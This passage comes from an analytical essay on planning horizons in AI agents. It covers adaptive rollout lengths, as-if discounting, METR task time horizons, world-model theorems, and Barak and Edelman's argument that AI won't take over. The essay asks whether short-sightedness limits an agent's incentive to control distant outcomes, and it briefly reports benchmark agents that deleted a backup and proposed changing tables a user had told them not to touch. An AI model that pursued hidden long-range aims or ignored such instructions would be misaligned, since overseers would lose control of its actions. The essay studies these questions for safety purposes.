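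Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the fixed cap on rollout length. Their agent learns only from a stored dataset, without trying actions itself. It trains 100 models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that they lack data. A rollout continues until the disagreement exceeds the largest value found anywhere in the dataset, or until the episode would have ended. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

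Because that threshold is based on the models' disagreement, it changes when the models improve. If better models halved the disagreement everywhere, the threshold would halve too, and each rollout would stop where it did before. Rollouts get longer only if the models improve more in imagined situations than in recorded ones. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a threshold fixed in advance to decide how much of each rollout to use in training a robot's world model. With a fixed threshold, any fall in uncertainty can lengthen the rollouts, up to the maximum the designer allows.

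### When a shorter rollout is the riskier choice

Ni and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which shorten the rollouts. The average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 45.1 with the threshold at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, and to 22.5 with it at the 90th. These results suggest that a short horizon is not always the cautious choice when the model is imperfect.

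The reason is that each rollout ends with an estimate from the value function, and in these agents that estimate was far too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate at the end of a five-step rollout keeps 95% of its weight, while one at the end of a 200-step rollout keeps only 13%. Shortening the rollout therefore made the agent rely less on a fairly good model and more on a bad value function. Most methods that learn from stored data avoid this problem by penalising actions the data don't cover, but Ni and colleagues chose not to do this. The best method with such penalties averaged 83.6 on the same datasets, so lengthening rollouts is not the only remedy for inflated values.

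The best rollout length therefore depends on how accurate the model is relative to the value function. *Look Before Leap* (2025) derives a bound for agents that simulate k steps and then use a value function. The bound implies that looking further ahead helps when the value function's error exceeds the model's uncertainty. Experience can improve both, and if the value function improves faster, the best lookahead may shrink even as the model gets better. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) similarly argues that, during training, an agent with a good policy may benefit from shortening its rollouts, or from abandoning the model and refining its policy on real data alone.

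Other adaptive agents respond to quantities not directly linked to model error. *RISE* (2026), a driving system, extends its rollout in each scene only while the expected improvement in its plan justifies computing another step. It can also skip the rollout and plan from what it sees. More efficient computing could therefore lengthen its rollouts with no change in its model. The method in *Progressive Experience Fusion*, which steers instruments through blood vessels, resets its planning horizon at every step according to how widely its candidate plans still differ.

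Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, apply the idea to agents built on language models, which predict the results of their actions in text. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success with a fixed lookahead peaked at three steps. The world model predicted fewer facts correctly the further ahead it simulated. Agents that chose their own lookahead at each step succeeded more often and used less computation. In the version trained by reinforcement learning, the agent received a small penalty for each simulated step, so it had to learn when simulation was worth the penalty. These agents looked further ahead in environments with longer tasks. Even with a perfect model, the penalty would give them a reason to stop whenever another simulated step would not change the decision.

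Liu and colleagues also tried a much larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to make the predictions. It had not been trained on ALFWorld, and the agents did worse with it than with small models that had been, at least when the agents had no chance to learn how to use it. General improvements in AI models may therefore do little to improve an agent's rollouts until someone trains the model on that agent's environment.

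### When noisy forecasts make a patient agent look short-sighted

An agent can neglect the distant future even if it has no horizon setting. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a decision-maker who is perfectly patient, so a reward in 100 days matters as much as the same reward today. The decision-maker can't see future rewards directly and has to simulate them. Simulating a reward t steps away gives a signal s, which equals the true value plus random noise. The decision-maker also starts with a prior belief that rewards of this type have mean μ and a certain variance.

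The best estimate combines the two:

estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ)

D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance at t / prior variance)

When the noise is small, D(t) is close to 1 and the estimate follows the simulation. When the noise is large, D(t) is close to 0 and the estimate falls back on the prior. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the distance t, then

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the noise variance added per step divided by the prior variance. If the prior average is zero, the decision-maker treats a distant reward, on average, as though it were worth D(t) times its true value. Gabaix and Laibson call this "as-if discounting".

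With α = 0.1, an outcome 100 steps away gets a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. With α = 0.01, it gets a weight of 0.5. Suppose the biscuit agent counts all days equally and could spend £30 today on a scheme that will bring in £100 in 100 days. If its prior is that such schemes bring in nothing on average, it will typically value the scheme at £9 with the noisier forecasts (α = 0.1) and turn it down. With the same goal but better forecasts (α = 0.01), it will typically value the scheme at £50 and accept.

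How far ahead the agent can see in this sense depends on how its forecast errors grow. Under the formula above, the weight falls to one half at t = 1/α, so cutting the noise variance to a tenth moves that point ten times further out, for example from 10 steps to 100. If the errors instead grew by 50% at each step, the same cut would move the point only about three steps further out.

The pattern changes when the prior average isn't zero. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who spots a distant pothole. Hitting it will do 4 units of damage, and swerving is as bad as 2 units. Most potholes do about 1 unit of damage, with a prior variance of 1. The noise variance at this distance is 9, so the driver's average estimate of the damage is 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3, and the driver stays on course. If the noise variance were 1, the average estimate would be 2.5 and the driver would swerve. But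 if potholes usually did 3 units of damage, even a driver who could see almost nothing would swerve. Poor foresight makes an agent neglect distant outcomes only if it expects them to be unimportant by default.

The estimate also requires a measure of how noisy the agent's simulations are. The planners that Jiang and colleagues studied had no such measure, so a designer had to shorten their horizon. An agent that shrinks each forecast by the right amount automatically gets much of the protection that a shorter horizon provides, and this protection weakens as its forecasts improve.

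An observer could mistake such an agent for an impatient one. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who did not know about the noise and fitted a standard model of discounting to the agent's choices would recover D(t) as its discount function. The agent would also change its mind as impatient people do. With α = 0.1 and a prior average of zero, it would typically prefer £10 today to £15 in ten days, because it values the later sum at £7.50. But it would typically prefer £15 in 110 days to £10 in 100 days, because it values them at £1.25 and 91p. One way to tell a patient agent from an impatient one is to give it better forecasts and see whether it starts to act on them.

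Gabaix and Laibson cite an example of this in monkeys, from a 2015 study by Blanchard and Hayden. When the monkeys chose between earlier and later rewards in an abstract computer task, they behaved as if they discounted delayed rewards by 10% per second. In a foraging task with the same timing, also on a screen, they hardly discounted at all. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the monkeys seemed impulsive in the abstract task because they had difficulty understanding it.

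The evidence on people supports the same conclusion. Older people discount future rewards less, and people with more experience of a task put it off less. In one experiment, subjects who had an extra hour to think about how to spread out some work made more patient choices. Teaching older American workers how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments led more of them to keep working. A person's measured patience in one area of life also only weakly predicts their patience in another, which is hard to explain if patience is a single fixed trait.

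Several of these findings have other possible explanations. Older and younger people differ in much more than their ability to forecast. Gabaix and Laibson also accept that true impatience exists alongside the effect they describe. The monkey study is harder to explain in other ways, because the same animals faced the same delays in both tasks.

In this model the agent's objective horizon was long from the start. It could already have a control incentive over a distant outcome and fail to act on that incentive only because its forecasts were too noisy. An owner who took its behaviour as proof of a short-sighted goal would not expect it to start acting on the incentive when the forecasts improved.

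### How a value function reaches past the lookahead

TD-MPC2 simulates a few steps and then asks a value function what the rest of the future is worth. With a lookahead of H steps, the score of a plan is

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹R_H + γᴴV(s_H)

where s_H is the last simulated state and V is the value function. *HaM-World* scores its plans with the same formula. Hansen and colleagues note that a planner that maximised only the H simulated rewards would find plans that are best in the short run and unlikely to be best overall. Adding V makes the score an estimate of the full objective.

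Suppose the biscuit agent looks three days ahead with γ = 0.99. It can place its usual order, which earns £5 a day over those three days. Or it can agree to stock a slow-selling new biscuit, which earns £4 a day and brings a £100 bonus from the supplier in 50 days. Apart from the bonus, profits after the third day are the same for both choices.

| | Usual order | New biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated profit over three days | £14.85 | £11.88 |
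| Value of the bonus after three days, γ⁴⁷ × £100 | £0 | £62.35 |
| The same value seen from today, γ⁵⁰ × £100 | £0 | £60.50 |
| Total score | £14.85 | £72.38 |

The value function leads the agent to take the new biscuit instead of placing its usual order, even though its simulation stops 47 days before the bonus arrives.

If γ were 0.9, the bonus would be worth only 52p today, and the agent would place its usual order. It would do the same even if it could simulate all 50 days perfectly, because the bonus would still be worth only 52p. In this example, the discount factor determines whether the agent pursues the bonus, and the length of the lookahead makes no difference once the value function is accurate.

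The agent has to learn an accurate value function, V, and it does so by working backwards from rewards. After it has received a bonus once or twice, it raises its estimate for the situation one day before, then for the situation two days before, and so on. An agent with no experience of such bonuses, real or simulated, would not include one when valuing the new biscuit. V is also a long-range prediction, so an agent that uses it in place of simulation still faces prediction error, now in V itself.

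Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner that can avoid a penalty beyond its planning range. When an agent's proposed action might lead to a collision, their system takes over and searches a few steps ahead for a safe way round. In one example, the routes to the left and right of an obstacle earn about the same reward within the planner's range, but beyond it on the right is a puddle that would reduce the agent's reward. The planner goes left because it also uses a learned value function that accounts for the puddle.

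This system earned 29% more reward and intervened 76% less often than one whose only response to danger was a fixed routine such as braking. Banerjee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the recovery plans lose, and the limit shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. That shrinkage can still be slow, because a factor of γᴴ halves about every 7 steps when γ is 0.9 but only about every 69 steps when γ is 0.99. The computation needed for search grows exponentially with depth, so designers have a reason to keep the search short and improve the value function.

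*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) uses the shortest possible prediction horizon. Its agent predicts one step ahead for each available action and picks the action that most improves a learned estimate of its chance of reaching a distant goal. Singh's fix for the TwoRoom planner relied on a similar estimate.

Planners without such an estimate depend much more on their lookahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests how far from a target a planner can be and still tell good actions from bad ones. At each point in recordings of 16 tasks, the model predicted how close an expert's next five actions would come to the target, and did the same for 100 random alternatives. The recordings typically lasted about 33 steps. With five-step rollouts, the best model reliably ranked the expert's actions above the alternatives only for targets within about 30% of that length.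 No model did so when the target was the finished task. Longer rollouts extended the range. For planners like these, better long-range prediction would be a reason to look further ahead.

### Why frequent replanning lets short plans work

TD-MPC2 uses model predictive control, making a new plan after every action, so its predictions only have to stay accurate over the lookahead. If errors start at 0.001 and grow by half at each step without limit, a 50-step plan made once and followed without new observations would end with an error of more than 600,000. With the same error growth, an agent that looks three steps ahead and observes after every step never relies on a prediction with an error above about 0.0034, however long it runs.

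The same is true of milder errors. If an agent that orders biscuits underestimates sales, it corrects its stock figure whenever it counts the shelf. But an order placed tonight arrives in five days, and counting more often can't reduce the error that builds up before then. The delay between acting and seeing the effect sets a minimum useful lookahead, unless the value function already accounts for deliveries on their way.

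*Back on Track* (2026) uses replanning to limit what a planner has to do. A robot follows a trained policy most of the time, and the planner steps in to correct it. The planner looks for a short series of movements that will return the robot to a state from which the policy can finish the task, carries out the first part of the series, and returns control to the policy. It uses a learned value function to judge which states are good enough. The planner doesn't need a long horizon because it never has to complete the task itself. The system also uses a small, fast world model, because the robot has to evaluate many imagined movements while moving. Training gradually extended the model's rollouts from one step to 16.

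Replanning did not help the planner in TwoRoom because new observations correct the agent's picture of the present but not a faulty score. Replanning also doesn't help after an irreversible mistake. For example, a shop that has signed a year's contract with the wrong supplier still has to pay, even if it revises its forecast every evening.

### Which short horizons will lengthen as models improve

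Planning horizons tied to a fixed error threshold are the most clearly temporary. They lengthen as the model improves, without anyone's approval, until they reach a cap or planning further would take too much computation. As-if discounting also fades as the model improves, and it has no cap. It is more troubling for anyone who relies on short-sightedness for safety, because the agent's goal already extends to the distant future and only its inability to predict that far keeps it from planning for it.

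A lookahead set by hand stays the same until someone has a reason to change it. If it was kept short to limit prediction error, competition for better performance will probably lead designers to lengthen it as models improve. If the reason was speed, as it partly was for *WIMLE*, a better model changes little. An agent with a good value function may keep its short lookahead longest, because lengthening it brings little benefit. But the short lookahead doesn't prevent such an agent from pursuing long-run aims, because it never limited the agent's objective.

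The discount factor limited the agent's objective horizon, and better prediction did not change the discount factor in any of these experiments. Xiao and colleagues held it constant in their maze, and Ni and colleagues treat it as a given part of the problem. A builder who tuned it for the best real results, as Jiang and colleagues did, would raise it as the data improved, and could automate the tuning. The agent's objective horizon would then grow with its model's accuracy, with no further human decision. Without automatic tuning, a biscuit agent with γ = 0.9 will keep ignoring the £100 bonus, however well it can predict the bonus.

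## What long tasks show about the foresight of language-model agents

An owner can look up the biscuit agent's discount factor, but an agent built on a language model usually has no such setting, and its code doesn't fix how many steps ahead it looks before it edits a file or sends an email. The length of the tasks it can finish doesn't necessarily show how far ahead it plans, because an agent that can check its work as it goes may finish a very long task with little foresight. For the best models, that length rose from a few minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. If foresight had grown as fast, the argument from prediction error would already apply to these agents.

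### How METR measures task length

The standard figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It rates each task by how long a human expert takes to finish it. An agent's task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

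Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, it succeeds that often only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

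An agent with a 50% horizon can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula H = ln(s)/ln(p) assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't fit this agent, whose failures were far from independent.

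In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows how long the best models' horizon took to double.

| Period | Old task set | Revised task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

To measure progress over the longest period, METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The faster pace since 2023 comes from lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

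### Measurements near the ceiling

Models soon became too capable for the revised set to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

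Because there are so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tested this in March 2026 by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Despite the better record, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without failures on easy tasks.

The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

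In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

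Equal steps on this scale aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons are also shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

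### Why a week-long task may need little foresight

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. This measure does not record how far ahead the agent predicts or how long it works, which is usually several times less than the human time. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent can make a change, run the program, read the error message and try again. As in model predictive control, the agent can use each new observation in place of a prediction. It has to remember what it has already tried, but it may never need to predict anything beyond the next test.

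In the biscuit shop, reorganising the stockroom might take a clerk a week, but the clerk would see each mistake immediately. Deciding whether to sign a year's supply contract might take an hour but require a forecast of the whole year. On METR's scale, the first task would be about 40 hours long and the second one hour.

The November update included some tasks without quick, automatic checks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Poor foresight could contribute to these failures, but so could a lack of training on such tasks. Scoring an argument also doesn't require predicting the future.

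How long a task an agent can complete also depends largely on whether it can write down its intermediate steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.5 reached 50% success on questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable. But the gap between minutes and days suggests that agents do long tasks mainly by working in steps rather than by thinking the whole task through before they start.

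### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or foresight. They gave a language model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The first experiment tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

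All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models could already do a single step.

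To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, the smaller models did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record was part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone. But the more errors the record contained, the more new errors every model made, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

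This is a form of compounding error, but its remedy differs from the one for errors in a world model's rollout. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped models that did not reason first. Telling them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

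Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do within one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 used reasoning and managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. The experiment still shows that an agent can get much better at long tasks without getting any better at predicting the future.

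### Reasoning that looks only at the next step

When a task does require planning, step-by-step reasoning can fail for a different reason. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that it often works like a greedy rule, which scores the available next steps and takes the one that looks best now. They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. For example, to find where a film's director went to university, the agent should go from the film to the director and then to the university. But a link from the film to a university where the crew shot a scene may look more relevant, and following it leads to the wrong answer.

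The researchers built such traps into the first step and compared three ways of choosing steps, all with the small language model LLaMA 3.1 8B. The greedy rule often fell into the traps, and so did beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each step looked. An agent that simulated a few steps before choosing avoided many more traps and recovered more often from early mistakes. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced a trap.

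The agent had complete and accurate information about where each link led, so prediction error did not cause these failures. The agent was short-sighted because the way it chose links did not use that information. A developer could therefore extend its foresight by adding a search procedure, without improving any model of the world. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this with FLARE, a method that simulates possible futures and replans after every step. With FLARE, the small model often did better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with step-by-step reasoning.

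The paper also proves that a greedy rule can do arbitrarily badly. Whenever the rule prefers one action to another, there is a possible world where the preferred action earns nothing and the other leads to an enormous reward. The proof allows the rule's scores for actions to ignore the future entirely, which an accurate value function would not do. Reinforcement learning may give language models scores that work like a value function. Written reasoning can also contain lookahead, for example when a model predicts what would happen if it deleted a file. The paper makes a strong case against choosing steps by their immediate appeal, but it doesn't establish that current reasoning models choose this way.

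### Where long tasks go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks gradually longer and recorded where agents failed. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones online, for example, takes at least eight actions. An agent's wasted actions, such as clicking the same broken button 50 times, do not add to the task's length.

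The tests used versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 and produced more than 3,100 records of agents at work. Success typically stayed steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early for websites and robots and later for operating systems and databases. A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 40.

Planning errors were common and did the most damage when they came early. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. Other failures had more to do with memory. A user told an agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposed a clean-up that would have changed them. The instruction was still in the text the agent could read, but it no longer affected what the agent did. Better prediction might have saved the backup, but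 it would not have made the agent follow the instruction.

The paper concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Evidence from two families of models is too narrow to establish that, and agents' task time horizons have grown a great deal since. Some of the sharp drops may also come from how the benchmark lengthens tasks. For websites and robots, it mainly combines separate short tasks into one. An agent that succeeds at each part 80% of the time would complete a three-part task 51% of the time and a five-part task 33% of the time, even with no loss of ability. METR wouldn't count such a bundle as a longer task, since it regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

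### Forecasting as a more direct test

A researcher could measure foresight more directly by asking a model for the probability of a future event and comparing the answer with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Asking about the same events a week, a month and a year ahead would show how quickly accuracy falls as the model forecasts further ahead.

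The score means little without a comparison. If a type of event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 10% will average 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular case. The same score would be excellent for events that happen half the time. The useful horizon ends where the model no longer does better than this kind of simple guess.

Testing a model's forecasts of the year ahead takes a year, by which time the model is likely to be out of date. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's training data ended, but then they have to stop the model from looking up the answers.

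Even an excellent forecaster might lack the foresight needed for planning, which requires predicting the effects of possible actions. Most forecasting questions are about events the forecaster doesn't affect. A shop owner, by contrast, wants to know how sales would change if the shop raised its prices. Such predictions are harder to check, because the owner sees only the result of the action the shop takes.

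### Why competence at long goals requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* works out what an agent must know if it can achieve long goals. The paper defines a goal's depth as the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in sequence. It considers an agent whose chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

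Let P be the true probability that an action in some situation leads to a particular next situation. The paper proves that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can calculate an estimate, P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at a depth of 10 and 0.075 at a depth of 100. An agent can fail often and still need an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent needs to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.07 at a depth of 1,000.

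In the proof, a researcher extracts the probability by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose P is the chance that the shop sells out after an order of 60 packets. The agent has to place this order 100 times, and it can aim either for the shop to sell out at most 30 times or for it to sell out more than 30 times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals, and a capable agent picks the more likely one. The researcher repeats the choice with a threshold of 31, then 32, and so on. If the agent switches goals at about 50, P must be about 0.5. The agent's behaviour therefore contained the information, even if nobody ever gave the agent an explicit world model.

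A myopic agent doesn't need such a model. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is to work. If the agent picks the more reliable of two suppliers, that supplier might deliver 90% of the time or only 9%.

### What this means for training on long tasks

The theorem makes it hard to build an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks but ignorant of the consequences of its actions. A developer who trains an agent to achieve many different long goals also trains it to learn how its world responds, whether or not the design includes a world model. Keeping the agent's predictions poor would limit the competence that the developer wants.

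It is less clear how much foresight comes with this competence, because the theorem guarantees accuracy only for single steps. Suppose each step of a rollout had a 7.5% chance of going wrong, the largest error the theorem allows at a depth of 100 in the example above. The rollout would more likely than not have gone wrong by the ninth step. The agent can still achieve goals of depth 100 because it sees the real situation after every action. Its model may be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but success at long goals doesn't prove that it is.

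An agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned that a rare event, such as its supplier going bankrupt, can happen at all. If P is 0.01, the permitted error at a depth of 100 is 0.015, which is larger than P.

The result also doesn't show what the agent wants or whether it uses the model to plan. In the theorem, someone else supplies the goals. Training an agent only on immediate goals doesn't guarantee that it has no world model, since the theorem shows only that such an agent doesn't need one. A language model may have learned a good deal about long-run consequences from text before anyone trains it to act.

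The paper suggests that overseers could extract the hidden model and check an agent's plans against it. It tests the extraction in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the extracted models became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error was still low.

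Real agents depart from those conditions in other ways too. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states that the agent can see in full, where the rules never change and the agent can always get from any state to any other. A shop that goes bankrupt can't return to its earlier state. METR's results also don't meet the standard, because they measure average success on a limited set of tasks, while the theorem requires a minimum level of success on every goal it covers. (The proof itself uses only a small subset of the possible goals.)

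*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and see only part of their situation. The extension requires δ to be below one half, and its guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, limiting the error to 0.08 takes goals about 200 deep, compared with about 90 in the original theorem. The paper also proves a version that needs far fewer kinds of goal, for agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

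Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof of the extension to partial observability have no deadline, so after its first action an agent can achieve them by moving at random until it succeeds. The agent may not know when it has succeeded. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, as an agent that discounts future rewards has reason to do. The extension is therefore weaker evidence about practical agents than its title suggests.

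Both results also imply a limit on long-term competence. If nobody can learn how some part of the world responds to actions, no agent can meet the theorem's standard for deep goals there, however capable it is elsewhere. Finishing week-long software projects shows that an agent can learn how software behaves, but not that it could learn how a market or an election will respond to its actions.

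## Whether long-term strategy in human affairs is predictable enough to reward better models

A programmer can test a code change within seconds, but testing a company's ten-year strategy takes years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that superior intelligence brings little advantage in this kind of strategy. If they are right, better models will extend reliable prediction only up to a limit, which they will reach early for decisions where long-run incentives matter most.

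### The argument from diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning far ahead, through a lot of complexity, and accounting for many other people. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is an example. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Writing software to a specification is also short-term, so AI agents that finish week-long programming tasks do not refute their essay. They do weaken one of its supporting arguments, that reinforcement learning had so far achieved little outside games and other simple settings.

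The central claim is about how much a forecaster can gain over a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will resemble an average year. One way to measure this is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / simple rule's error)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does no better than a baseline rule has a skill of 0. Barak and Edelman argue that in many real systems even the best possible forecaster's skill falls to about zero at some finite distance into the future, as it appears to in weather forecasting. They call such systems "chaotic", though they don't mean that every one meets the mathematical definition. Extra intelligence helps most at middle distances. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopelessly hard.

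Barak and Edelman then compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could understand the reason and check the results. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to someone who has worked through an enormous tree of replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful outside chess because the real world is too unpredictable. They accept that someone may build an AI that plans over the long term, but doubt that it would have much advantage over people with short-term AI tools.

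A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, so the essay would have to rule out every such strategy. General arguments about unpredictability can make such a strategy seem less likely, but they can't rule it out.

### Leaders and measured intelligence

Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to conscripts. Scores ranged from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and members of parliament averaged 6.4. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, although the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to long-term leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above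 average. Companies pay their leaders so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

The figures come from *Who Becomes A Politician?* (2017), in which Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion about ability. They found that Swedish politicians were more able than the people they represented, even after allowing for family background, and inferred that individual competence was key to their selection.

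A larger study of the same kind of data, *Are CEOs born leaders?* by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, gives the essay mixed support. It examined 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Psychologists' ratings of the conscripts' maturity, energy and emotional stability predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. These traits and height together explained little of the difference in pay between chief executives, and even less of the difference in how they ran their companies. But pay and company size rose with the traits in nearly a straight line, which one would expect to flatten if ability stopped helping at the top.

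We would also expect moderately high scores if leadership requires several qualities at once. Suppose boards choose the best person in a thousand on the sum of ten equally important and unrelated qualities, one of which is intelligence. The people they choose will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more intelligence helps every candidate at every level. Knüpfer and colleagues also suggest, in a Science Norway article, that some very able people may not want the job. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that the evidence about leaders might be the weakest part of the essay, and Edelman agreed.

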